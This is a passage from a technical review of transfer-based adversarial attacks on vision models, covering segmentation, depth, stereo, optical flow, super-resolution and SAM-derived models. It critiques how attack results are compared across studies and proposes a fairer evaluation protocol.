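Liang and Pun's results are the exception. Their attack left SegFormer with only 12% of its accuracy when made on a convolutional model, and worked about as well in the other direction. The larger perturbation limit probably helped, but it can't explain most of the difference, because SegPGD left SegFormer with 72% under the same limit. SIA reduced SegFormer to 20.80 even without moving the labels, so most of the improvement seems to come from transforming the image and using momentum. Liang and Pun's attack also takes more computation than SegPGD, because it averages gradients over several copies of the image at every step.

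DPT was harder to fool than SegFormer in the same tests, as was SETR in those by Liu, Guo and Gao. Both DPT and SETR use a plain vision transformer as the backbone, which processes the image at a single resolution. SegFormer computes features at several resolutions, as convolutional networks do, which might make it easier to fool with attacks made on a convolutional surrogate.

An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is a convolutional model or a transformer could use surrogates of both kinds. Liu, Guo and Gao tried a version of this by changing BMAT's helper model while keeping DeepLabV3-Res50 as the surrogate. The attack lowered SETR's score to about 45.4 with FCN or PSPNet as the helper and to 41.86 with SegFormer, but GCNet, a convolutional helper, did almost as well at 42.61. *OmniPatch* (2026) also uses both kinds, adding a convolutional surrogate to train a single visible patch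 that is meant to work against either.

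## When are two attacks compared fairly?

Most of the segmentation studies gave every attack the same L-infinity limit, usually 8/255. Without a limit, an attacker could paint over the whole photograph. The limit caps the largest change to any colour value but not how many values change that much, so one attack can beat another partly by altering the image more. An attack can also win because it uses more computation or because its surrogate resembles the target. A success rate means little unless the study also reports the limit, how much the image changed, the computation used and the surrogate.

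### The same limit, different perturbations

The tests of SegTrans, the attack that shows the surrogate only pieces of the image, are a good example. Song and colleagues ran all their attacks with a limit of 8/255 and measured the size of each perturbation by its peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the average squared change per colour value, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. When PSNR drops by 10 decibels, MSE is multiplied by ten. On the 0–255 scale, the typical (root mean square) change is 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20).

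The table gives the results on PASCAL VOC images, averaged over three ResNet-50 surrogates. The target was DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone, and the last column shows how many mIoU points the target lost.

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | Typical change (0–255 scale) | mIoU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.7 | 3.3 | 37.7 |
| EBAD | 37.7 | 3.3 | 47.4 |
| Momentum | 32.2 | 6.3 | 50.2 |
| SegTrans | 30.6 | 7.5 | 60.7 |

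SegTrans made about five times the squared change that PGD did. It used nearly the whole budget, since changing every value by eight steps would give a PSNR of 30.1. Its PSNR was about 6 decibels below the average of the other methods, which means nearly four times the squared change, though Song and colleagues call it only slightly lower.

Larger perturbations don't fully explain why some attacks do more damage. EBAD, which balances the losses of several surrogates, altered the images no more than PGD but caused about 10 points more damage. Momentum nearly doubled the typical change to the images but caused only 3 points more damage than EBAD.

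Song and colleagues also tested SegTrans with other limits, which allows a rough comparison between changes of equal size. With a limit of 4/255, SegTrans lowered the same target's score by at least 48.4 points on average. Its typical change can't have exceeded 4 steps, which is close to the 3.3 of PGD and EBAD. At this limit, SegTrans's lead falls from 23 points to about 11 over PGD and from 13 points to about 1 over EBAD, so most of its apparent advantage over EBAD seems to come from using more of the budget.

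The table leaves out two other baselines, D-Scaling and Advanced-FGSM (an attack designed for classifiers), because their figures are identical in all three of these tests and therefore unreliable. The figures probably belong to D-Scaling, since Advanced-FGSM did about as well as momentum or better in every other test. Similarly, TranSegPGD and CosPGD have the same four VOC figures in the PSNR results.

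### Comparing an average with a maximum

Comparisons are harder still when studies use different norms. For any perturbation,

mean absolute change ≤ typical change ≤ largest change

An L-infinity limit therefore caps all three quantities, but a limit on the mean leaves the other two free to be much larger.

SMBEA, the ensemble attack on saliency models, has a limit of the second kind. After five batches of surrogates, its budget for saliency was an L1 norm of 0.078, with colour values between 0 and 1. Che and colleagues write that they averaged the norm over the number of pixels, but not how they treated the three colour values in each pixel. There are two possibilities:

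| | Average over colour values | Sum over the three colours in each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change per colour value | 0.078 (20 steps) | 0.026 (6.6 steps) |
| Possible with a limit of 8/255 (0.031)? | No | Yes |
| Highest possible PSNR at the full budget | 22.2 dB | 31.7 dB |

If 0.078 is the mean change per colour value, at least one value must change by 0.078 or more, which exceeds an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The paper doesn't settle the question, but 0.078 is more likely the mean change per pixel, summed over its colour values. Dividing the L1 norm of a colour image by its number of pixels gives that sum, and the published step size is too small to produce a mean change of 0.078 per colour value.

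Even on the second reading, SMBEA's budget is not equivalent to 8/255. The attack could change every value by 0.026, which gives a PSNR of 31.7 dB, or change only one value in ten by 0.26. Both perturbations have the same L1 norm, but the second has ten times the squared change and a PSNR of 21.7 dB. Che and colleagues report the L1 limit but not the PSNR, so readers cannot tell whether SMBEA's perturbations were fainter or stronger than those of the segmentation attacks.

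Classifier studies often use a looser limit of 16/255, which allows four times the squared change that 8/255 does and a PSNR as low as 24.0 dB. High success rates on classifiers are therefore not directly comparable with results on segmentation models at 8/255.

### Measuring what a viewer would notice

PSNR measures the size of a perturbation but ignores its pattern. People notice noise in a clear sky more easily than in grass. The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to account for this by comparing small patches of the two images. For a clean patch a and an altered patch b,

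SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² its variance and σₐ_b the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. The score for an image is the average over its patches, and 1 means that the images are identical.

The next table applies the formula to grey patches with a mean brightness of 0.5. In every case, each pixel changes by eight steps.

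| Clean patch | Change | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Every pixel brighter | 30.1 | 0.998 |
| Flat | Checkerboard of brighter and darker pixels | 30.1 | 0.48 |
| Textured (variance 0.02) | The same checkerboard | 30.1 | 0.98 |

The L-infinity norm and the PSNR are the same in all three cases, but SSIM drops sharply only when the checkerboard covers a flat patch, where a viewer would be most likely to see it.

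Colour distance (ΔE) and LPIPS are two other common measures, and in both a lower number means a smaller visible difference. ΔE estimates how different two colours look to a person, using a formula based on experiments with human observers. It treats each pixel separately, so it doesn't account for the way a busy texture hides noise. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and compares the activations in several layers, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original.

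"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric" (2018) introduced LPIPS and showed that it agreed with people's judgments of image similarity more often than PSNR or SSIM did. The paper's tests covered distortions such as blur, compression and the errors of image-processing networks, but not adversarial perturbations. Because LPIPS is based on a neural network, an attack might also mislead it.

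The measures can disagree badly on adversarial images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared 23 transfer attacks on image classifiers with a PGD baseline, all with a limit of 16/255. These are some of their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | VGG-19 fooled (%) | ViT fooled (%) | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Colour distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
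| PGD | 72.7 | 21.2 | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 |
| Momentum | 78.1 | 31.4 | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 |
| DI | 99.1 | 36.9 | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 |
| RFA | 68.7 | 73.3 | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 |
| CDA | 99.2 | 82.1 | 24.2 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 |

RFA, which uses a surrogate trained to resist attacks, has the best SSIM of any attack in the study but the second-worst PSNR and colour distance. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its smooth perturbations, which leave the image's structure mostly intact. The flat patch in the example above behaved the same way when every pixel became brighter.

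To check their measurements, Zhao and colleagues asked ten graduate students to judge 3,000 pairs of adversarial images made from ten photographs. The students rated attacks like CDA, in which a trained network generates the perturbation, as the most visible, which broadly agrees with the measures. However, they don't report how often each measure matched the students' choices, so the study can't show which one best matches human judgement. The students also knew about adversarial examples, and ten photographs is a small sample.

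No single measure can safely replace human viewers. For this reason, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report nine measures in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, and they still regard tests with people as the natural next step.

### Does better transfer require a more visible change?

Zhao and colleagues found that almost all the transfer attacks they tested were more visible than PGD, and concluded that improving transfer may make attacks less stealthy. DI, the random-resizing attack also known as DI-FGSM, was an exception in their results. It raised the success rate on VGG-19 from 72.7% to 99.1% with almost no change in PSNR, SSIM, colour distance or LPIPS. Momentum raised the success rate by only about 5 points and made the changes to the image much more visible.

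Dai and colleagues argue that the apparent conflict comes from comparing attacks at a fixed perturbation limit. In their tests at a limit of 16/255, PGD was less visible than stronger attacks, but its success rate was only about 32%. They then varied the limit from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted each attack's success against its visibility. The stronger attacks reached 32% with much smaller perturbations, and at that success rate they were less visible than PGD on the reported measures.

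Zhao and colleagues compared how visible the attacks are under the same perturbation limit, while Dai and colleagues compared how visible they are at the same success rate. The second comparison is closer to an attacker's choice, because an attacker with a stronger method can lower the limit and still fool the target.

The same approach changed the ranking of attacks designed to be hard to see. With a vision transformer as the surrogate and a success rate of about 63%, the study's three attacks of this kind had LPIPS scores of 0.156, 0.162 and 0.320. STOPS, a strong transfer attack with a modified update step, scored 0.042.

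That modification, called ST, penalises perturbations that push values to the limit. It doesn't lower the L-infinity norm, because some values still reach the limit. But when Dai and colleagues added it to the momentum attack at 16/255, the success rate rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%, and PSNR rose from 26.9 to 29.5, which means the squared change fell by almost half. They suspect that fewer values now reach the limit. Part of the original perturbation was evidently visible without helping the attack, so two attacks with the same norm can succeed about equally often and still look different.

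*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* provides a smaller example. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) compares a new attack that has no fixed limit with a conventional one, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target:

| Attack | Success rate (%) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 4/255 | 5.2 | 0.863 |
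| Conventional, 8/255 | 15.4 | 0.788 |
| Conventional, 16/255 | 43.4 | 0.603 |
| New attack, no fixed limit | 100 | 0.781 |

The fairest comparison for the new attack is with the conventional attack at 8/255, which has nearly the same SSIM. The new attack performs much better in that comparison, but it concentrates its changes on the main object, so averaging SSIM over the whole image may understate how visible they are.

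Raising the norm limit makes an attack both more visible and more successful, but the most visible images from a given attack are not necessarily the ones that transfer. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, compared human ratings with the number of models each image fooled and found no clear relationship for most of the attacks in the study. These attacks had no norm limit and targeted classifiers, so the result may not hold for the faint perturbations common in segmentation research.

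### Steps and computing time

Giving every attack the same number of steps can make a comparison unfair, because a step can take far longer in one attack than in another. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and tested 11 transfer attacks in detail. When each targeted attack ran for 100 steps, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, a more elaborate momentum attack. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images.

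The usual 40 steps can also be too few. MIDI-FGSM's success rate was below 20% after 40 steps but reached nearly 80% when it ran for longer. Even the longer run took less time than 40 steps of another attack, Admix-FGSM.

Many attacks average the gradients of several altered copies of the image at each step, which multiplies the computation required. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, an attack called VT with 20 copies beat DI with one copy, by 68.6% to 65.4%. When both used 20 copies, DI won by 76.5% to 68.6%. The unequal comparison would have wrongly suggested that VT, the newer method, was an improvement over DI.

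SegTrans raises a similar issue because it computes the loss on five partial images at each step. Over its usual ten steps, that makes 50 gradient computations, compared with 10 for PGD. In Song and colleagues' tests, SegTrans was nevertheless only 18% slower than PGD on PASCAL VOC (1.93 images per second versus 2.36) and 23% slower on Cityscapes, perhaps because a graphics processor can handle several images at once. Song and colleagues put the difference at no more than 6%, which doesn't match their own figures. EBAD was about half as fast as SegTrans. The comparison would be more informative if PGD and momentum also used five altered copies per step.

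Some attacks get worse with more steps, so adding steps until every attack has used the same computing time would not be fair either. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks on classifiers peaked within about ten steps and then began to overfit, while most other kinds needed more. They therefore used 10 steps for momentum attacks and 50 for the rest. Gu and colleagues found that the best number of steps for attacks on segmentation models also depends on the surrogate.

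An attacker who can't query the target can't directly find the best number of steps. Suya and colleagues found that success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, long before success on the target stopped rising. The surrogate's loss was also a poor guide, since against one target trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten steps while the loss kept rising. One reasonable solution is to choose the number of steps on a model that is neither a surrogate nor a target. Choosing it on the target itself would give the attack information that a pure transfer attacker doesn't have.

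Step size also matters because it affects how much of the budget an attack can use in a given number of steps and how quickly it overfits. Dai and colleagues followed common practice and gave PGD a step size 1.25 times that of the other attacks. Such choices are harmless if the final perturbations are measured, but a shared L-infinity limit can conceal their effect.

### Surrogates, targets and baselines

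Sharing a backbone between surrogate and target can matter more than the choice of attack. In Song and colleagues' comparison on PASCAL VOC, PGD lowered the mIoU of PSPNet-Res50 by 23.7 points and SegTrans lowered it by 43.1. The surrogate was an FCN, apparently with a MobileNet backbone, since the SegTrans figure matches their result for that model. When the surrogate FCN used the target's ResNet-50 backbone, SegTrans lowered mIoU by 69.9 points. Changing the backbone therefore added about 27 points, more than the roughly 19 gained by replacing PGD with SegTrans.

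A test with a shared backbone may also be so easy that mediocre attacks score nearly as well as good ones. In that last case, the target's score could fall only 1.7 points further. Suya and colleagues found the same problem with classifiers, where nearly every attack approaches 100% success on undefended models if the perturbation limit is generous. The differences grew when they halved the limit to 8/255, used targeted attacks or chose targets trained to resist attacks.

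Knowing the target's training data is another hidden advantage for an attacker. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) points out that most evaluations assume the attacker knows the target's training dataset and list of labels. Segmentation studies usually make the same assumption, because they train surrogates and targets on the same public dataset.

For a fair comparison, the rival attacks also need the same resources as the new one. In an example from Suya and colleagues, the query-based attack ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average with surrogates, while its rival, Square Attack, needed 2,317 without them. They then gave Square Attack the same surrogates, first trying images made on the surrogates and running Square Attack only on those that failed to transfer. The average fell to 117 queries. SMBEA's rivals may have been at a similar disadvantage, with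 fewer surrogates.

Results for even a standard baseline vary a great deal between studies. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified in two studies of classifiers, both of which used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The second study is the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where the plain attack is PGD without the random start.

| Study and attack | Inception-v3 | ViT |
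|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, PGD | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, plain attack | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, momentum | 55.8 | 31.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, momentum | 37.4 | 14.5 |

The plain attack in the first study did better than the momentum attack in the second. The number of steps can't explain the whole difference, because both momentum attacks took ten steps. The pretrained weights may be partly responsible. Wang and colleagues note that recent versions of the ResNet models in the software library torchvision are more robust than the old ones, and they recommend that everyone use the newer weights.

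Baseline scores in segmentation vary in the same way, even when the perturbation limit, step size and number of steps are identical. Researchers therefore can't rely on a rival attack's score from an earlier paper and have to run both attacks on the same copies of the models.

An average success rate can also overstate how well an attack transfers if it includes the surrogate. Dai and colleagues average over eight models, one of which is the surrogate. If PGD fooled the surrogate almost every time, its average of 32% means it fooled the other seven only about 22% of the time.

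An attacker usually has to save the altered image as a file, which rounds every colour value to a whole number from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues found that several studies test unrounded images instead. Rounding makes little difference to large perturbations, but rounding to the nearest whole number erases any change smaller than 0.5. The DAG perturbations of 2017 typically changed values by only about 0.4, so many of those changes would be lost in an ordinary image file.

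### A protocol for comparing attacks

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, were already trying to make comparisons fairer by clipping all perturbations to a common L-infinity limit and reporting SSIM as well. The later studies suggest going further and comparing whole curves instead of single results. For a pixel-to-pixel task, the procedure could be:

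1. Choose the test images, surrogates and targets, and give every attack the same surrogates. Include targets whose backbones differ from those of the surrogates, and report them separately from targets with a shared backbone.
2. Set a common limit on computing time on the same hardware, and report the number of gradient computations. Within that limit, let each attack use the number of steps, step size and number of image copies that work best on a separate model.
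3. Run each attack with several perturbation limits, such as 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and save the results as ordinary image files.
4. Measure the saved images with PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and colour distance.
5. For each target, plot the damage against each measure of visibility, with one curve per attack. Compare the attacks where their visibility is equal and where their damage is equal.
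6. Show people images from attacks whose curves are close together or whose ranking depends on the measure. *SCOOTER* put the cost of human ratings at about $293 per attack.

The measure of damage depends on the task. For segmentation, it could be the percentage of its clean mIoU that the target model loses, which makes models with different clean scores easier to compare. For gaze prediction, it could be the drop in CC with the human map. A targeted attack on a gaze model also needs a plot of CC with the guide image's map.

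An attack whose curve is higher everywhere is better at every level of visibility tested. If two curves cross, the better choice depends on how large a change the attacker can make. For example, one attack might do more damage with faint perturbations, while the other becomes effective only with larger ones.

Song and colleagues ran part of this procedure when they tested SegTrans with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 32/255. Repeating that test for PGD, momentum and EBAD on the same models, and measuring how much the saved images changed, would show how much of SegTrans's lead remains when all four attacks change the image by the same amount.

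## Does transfer extend to depth, optical flow and models for other tasks?

Transferred perturbations can damage models that estimate stereo depth or motion, or that sharpen images. Perturbations made on an ordinary image classifier can also damage segmentation models. Depth prediction from a single photograph is the main exception so far, but there the attacker was aiming for an exact depth map. Whether two models produce the same kind of output is a poor predictor of whether an attack will transfer between them. A shared origin is usually a better predictor, though not a reliable one.

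### Depth from a single photograph

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, altered street photographs so that a depth model would return a map they had chosen. With an L-infinity limit of 0.02 (about five steps on the 0–255 scale), these white-box attacks made whole scenes appear 10% closer or farther, missing the target depth by less than 0.5%. They also erased cars and pedestrians from the depth map and lifted a car into the air.

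Wong and colleagues tested the transfer of perturbations meant to rescale the scene across three networks: Monodepth, its successor Monodepth2, and PackNet, which uses 3D convolutions. The perturbations did not transfer between PackNet and the other two. Transfer between Monodepth and Monodepth2 was slight and weakened as the perturbation limit rose, whereas it usually strengthens. Wong and colleagues suspect overfitting. Their attack ran for 500 steps, and a larger limit gives a long attack more room to fit the surrogate.

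A perturbation computed on Monodepth and Monodepth2 together fooled each model as well as one computed on that model alone. The two networks therefore share weaknesses that a single-model attack doesn't exploit. But the attacker had access to both networks, so the result doesn't show that the perturbation would fool a third.

The test is also strict. If the target map is 10% closer and the perturbation has no effect, the model's error against the target is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. A perturbation that ruined the depth map in some other way would produce an even larger error and count as a failure. This experiment measures control over the output, as did the attempts to make segmentation models draw Hello Kitty, and an untargeted attack might transfer better.

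### Stereo matching

A stereo network takes a left and a right image of the same scene and predicts disparity, the horizontal shift of each point between the two. Nearby points shift more, so disparity gives depth. In *Stereopagnosia* (2020), Wong, Mundhra and Soatto ran untargeted attacks on three stereo networks trained on KITTI, a dataset recorded from a moving car. The table gives the percentage of pixels whose disparity was wrong (off by more than three pixels and more than 5%) after an iterative attack with a perturbation limit of 0.02.

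| Attack made on | PSMNet | DeepPruner | AANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 3.27 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| PSMNet | 100 | 13.74 | 8.46 |
| DeepPruner | 31.20 | 100 | 5.81 |
| AANet | 48.08 | 22.25 | about 87 |

AANet was both the hardest target and the best surrogate. PSMNet, the easiest target, is the only one of the three networks without a component that explicitly matches features between the two images. Wong and colleagues suggest that AANet's perturbations transfer well because they attack 2D convolutions, which all three networks use, while the other two networks' perturbations also exploit 3D convolutions, which AANet lacks.

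Single-step attacks transferred better. A perturbation made on DeepPruner in one step raised PSMNet's error to 55.47%, compared with 31.20% for the iterative version. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, but perturbation size probably contributed. On PSMNet, the single-step attack changed the left image by 0.057 per pixel, summed over the three colours, compared with 0.021 for the iterative attack.

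Randomly resizing the images during the attack improved transfer, as it does for segmentation. In stereo, the attacker has to rescale the values in the correct disparity map as well as resize the map, because halving an image's width also halves every disparity.

Perturbations that were not tailored to any one image transferred best. In *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) trained a single pair of perturbations, one for each camera, to work on every scene in KITTI. Each consists of a 64 × 64-pixel tile repeated across the image. With the same limit of 0.02, the pair made on AANet raised DeepPruner's error to 52.66%, almost the same as a pair made on DeepPruner itself (52.74%). It raised PSMNet's error to 61.66%. A perturbation that has to work on thousands of images, and at every position in them, is less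 able to rely on quirks in how one surrogate responds to one image.

Berger and colleagues then changed the data too, adding the KITTI perturbations to computer-generated scenes from FlyingThings3D and testing networks trained on synthetic images. The table shows the average disparity error in pixels.

| Target | Clean | Perturbation made on AANet | Perturbation made on the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
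| AANet | 1.30 | 9.47 | 9.47 |
| DeepPruner | 1.25 | 6.60 | 14.77 |
| PSMNet | 1.27 | 6.86 | 18.88 |

The surrogate and target have different weights even where their architectures match, so none of these results is white-box. The attack still worked when the architecture, training data and test images all changed at once, but it added about two and a half to three times as much error when the architectures matched.

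### Optical flow

In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) pasted a visible circular patch into both video frames to try to reverse the motion predicted by optical flow models. Most of their tests were white-box. For the black-box test, they trained one patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and tried it on five other methods. They measured error as the average distance in pixels between the predicted and true motion.

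| Method | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 (surrogate) | 11.90 | 36.13 |
| PWC-Net (surrogate) | 11.03 | 11.01 |
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 86.12 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.39 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 17.44 |
| EpicFlow (classical method) | 4.52 | 4.66 |
| LDOF (classical method) | 9.20 | 9.17 |

The only unseen network that failed was FlowNetC, which is closely related to a surrogate, FlowNet2, a stack of several FlowNets. The other results provide little evidence about transfer because SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future also resisted patches made specifically for them. Their errors rose by at most 13%, so there was hardly any white-box effect to transfer. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox later concluded in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) that FlowNetC was the only truly vulnerable network among those they tested with patches.

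That conclusion does not extend to faint perturbations covering the whole frame. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) limited the L2 norm instead of the patch size and pushed the predicted motion towards zero. Its attacks on individual pairs of frames are white-box only. To test transfer, Schmalfuss and colleagues trained one perturbation per network on KITTI's training images and applied it to the test images. They apparently limited the typical change to 0.005, or 1.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. The table shows the distance in pixels between each network's predictions with and without the attack.

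| Attack made on | FlowNet2 | SpyNet | PWC-Net | RAFT | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 3.29 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| SpyNet | 2.69 | 2.25 | 2.19 | 1.87 | 2.14 |
| PWC-Net | 2.22 | 0.57 | 2.99 | 2.52 | 2.97 |
| RAFT | 1.17 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 3.52 | 3.95 |
| GMA | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.19 | 3.81 |

RAFT and GMA, the most accurate of the five, have similar designs, and RAFT's perturbation did slightly more damage to GMA than GMA's own did. Perturbations made on older networks also fooled both easily, but those made on RAFT and GMA had little effect on the older networks. Schmalfuss and colleagues noticed that the perturbations made on RAFT and GMA have fine-scaled patterns, and suggest that networks whose perturbations transfer rely on more general features. SpyNet, the least accurate network, was again both a good surrogate and a hard target.

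### Super-resolution

Super-resolution models enlarge a small image and fill in plausible detail. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked eight of them with 50 steps and a limit of 8/255, trying to move the enlarged image as far as possible from its clean version. They scored the damage with PSNR, comparing the outputs for the clean and attacked inputs. A lower PSNR therefore means a stronger attack here. These are the results for five of the models on 100 photographs:

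| Attack made on | EDSR | RCAN | ESRGAN | RRDB | CARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 16.14 | 25.82 | 16.26 | 23.57 | 32.80 |
| RCAN | 30.57 | 15.89 | 18.94 | 29.74 | 35.57 |
| ESRGAN | 28.64 | 28.59 | 9.57 | 24.46 | 33.30 |
| RRDB | 25.55 | 25.31 | 15.86 | 14.59 | 32.91 |
| CARN | 24.12 | 23.83 | 15.24 | 22.15 | 19.40 |

A PSNR of 24.12 corresponds to a typical difference of 16 steps per colour value, twice the largest change allowed in the input. CARN, with 1.1 million parameters and 34 convolutional layers, was the best surrogate for each of the other four models. RCAN, with 815 layers, was the worst. Demontis and colleagues similarly found that simpler classifiers were better surrogates on average. But an even smaller version of CARN was a weaker surrogate than CARN for most targets.

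ESRGAN and RRDB have the same architecture, but ESRGAN was trained to produce sharp, natural-looking textures and RRDB to match the original pixels. CARN, an unrelated model, was a better surrogate for each of them than the other was, so sharing the target's architecture gave the attacker no advantage over a well-chosen unrelated model. ESRGAN was the easiest target from every surrogate. Choi and colleagues explain this by saying that models trained for sharp textures amplify small changes in the input.

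### Attacks made on a classifier

In all the tests so far, the surrogate and target had the same task. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack that doesn't require this. It needs only a public image classifier and uses neither labels nor a loss for the target's task.

The attack takes the activations a₁ to aₙ in one of the classifier's middle layers and changes the image to reduce their standard deviation:

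s = √[(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)²]

where ā is the average activation. Lu and colleagues compare this to lowering the contrast of a photograph until the objects in it are hard to make out. A later layer detects a feature by computing a weighted sum of the activations, and the sum is large when the activations are high where the weights are high. Flattening the activations weakens that match.

Suppose four activations are (0, 0, 4, 0) and a later unit has the weights (−1, −1, 3, −1), so its output is 12. If the attack halves each activation's distance from their average of 1, the activations become (0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5) and the output falls to 6. The calculation is the same whether the unit helps to recognise a dog, draw a box around it or label its pixels, so the attack might work across tasks. This reasoning assumes that the target's middle layers respond to the image in a similar way.

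Middle layers worked best, as they did in Park and colleagues' attack on segmentation features. In early layers, the attack cannot flatten the activations much within the perturbation limit, and in late layers the activations are already fairly flat.

Lu and colleagues generated perturbations using VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 as surrogates and tested them on five object detectors and two segmentation models. They allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for segmentation. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they scored each model by how well its output on the perturbed image agreed with its output on the clean one, so a score of 100 means the attack had no effect. Every attack ran for 100 steps, and the table averages the results over all surrogates and targets.

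| Attack on the classifier | Detectors (mAP) | Segmentation models (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.3 | 22.6 |
| Momentum | 11.5 | 20.7 |
| Momentum with random resizing | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Dispersion reduction | 7.4 | 16.9 |

Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual accuracy score for detectors. Dispersion reduction did best, but its lead is smaller than the published averages suggest. Lu and colleagues report that it beat the best rival by 4.8 points on segmentation models, but their averages for the rivals include a weaker, 20-step version of each attack. Without that version, the lead is a little over 2 points.

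The PGD result is more surprising because the attack only tries to make a classifier give the wrong label, yet it left segmentation models with less than a quarter of their usual agreement. The comparison has no random-noise control, so some of this damage may come from the large distortion alone. The surrogate also didn't need to resemble the target. Both segmentation models have ResNet-101 backbones, but perturbations made on VGG-16 damaged them more than those made on ResNet-152.

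The method also worked on commercial systems. Lu and colleagues used VGG-16 to create adversarial images and tested them on the 2019 version of Google Cloud Vision. Its explicit-content filter recognised only 35% of explicit images, and its text reader got only 4.1% of words right. Each test used just 100 images.

The same perturbation can also fool both detectors and segmentation models. In 2017, Xie and colleagues found that perturbations made with DAG transferred to some extent between the two tasks. Cai and colleagues used their balanced ensemble, EBAD, to make single perturbations that fool both kinds of model, which helps an attacker who doesn't know which kind a system uses.

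### Segment Anything and the models built from it

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, outlines whatever object a user points to. A large image encoder turns the picture into features, and a small decoder combines these with the user's click or box to draw a mask. Developers often adapt SAM to a specialised task by fine-tuning the encoder and training a new decoder. Anyone can download the original encoder, so an attacker has access to a model closely related to the target even if the developer keeps the new model and its training data private.

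Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this risk in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*. They used the public encoder to push an image's features away from their clean values, then gave the image to models fine-tuned to outline shadows, camouflaged animals or organs in CT scans. They limited the perturbation to 10/255 and ran the attack for ten steps.

| Attack on the public encoder | Organs (Dice score, %) | Shadows (error rate, %) | Camouflaged objects (structural similarity) |
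|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 |
| Momentum | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| BSR (shuffled and rotated blocks) | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.414 |
| UMI-GRAT (Xia and colleagues) | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

The Dice score measures the overlap between two masks, and 100% is a perfect match. On camouflaged objects, the ordinary momentum attack did nearly as much damage as the new one. These pictures resemble the natural photographs that SAM learned from. Xia and colleagues measured how far the attack moved the features and found that, on these pictures, it lost almost none of its effect between the public encoder and the fine-tuned one, while on CT scans and shadows it lost much of it.

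Fine-tuning can make the public encoder's gradient misleading. By the chain rule, a pixel's effect on the final features is the product of the slopes of the layers in between. If two layers have slopes of 2 and 3, brightening the pixel raises a feature at a rate of 6. If fine-tuning changes the first slope to −1, the rate becomes −3, and an attacker who relies on the public encoder will change the pixel in the wrong direction.

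UMI-GRAT is meant to work despite such changes, without the attacker knowing what they are. At every step, it adds randomly weighted feature differences from the intermediate layers to the loss, so the perturbation can't depend too heavily on one exact set of slopes. It also starts from a perturbation that Xia and colleagues trained on 20,000 natural images. On CT scans, the random weighting accounted for almost all the gain. It lowered the momentum attack's Dice score from 40.83 to 6.34 by itself, while the learned start alone lowered it only to 37.54.

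These results are strong evidence that building on a public encoder is dangerous. They don't show how much of the danger comes from the inherited weights, because the comparison doesn't include an attack crafted using an unrelated encoder. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that such an attack might also do some damage.

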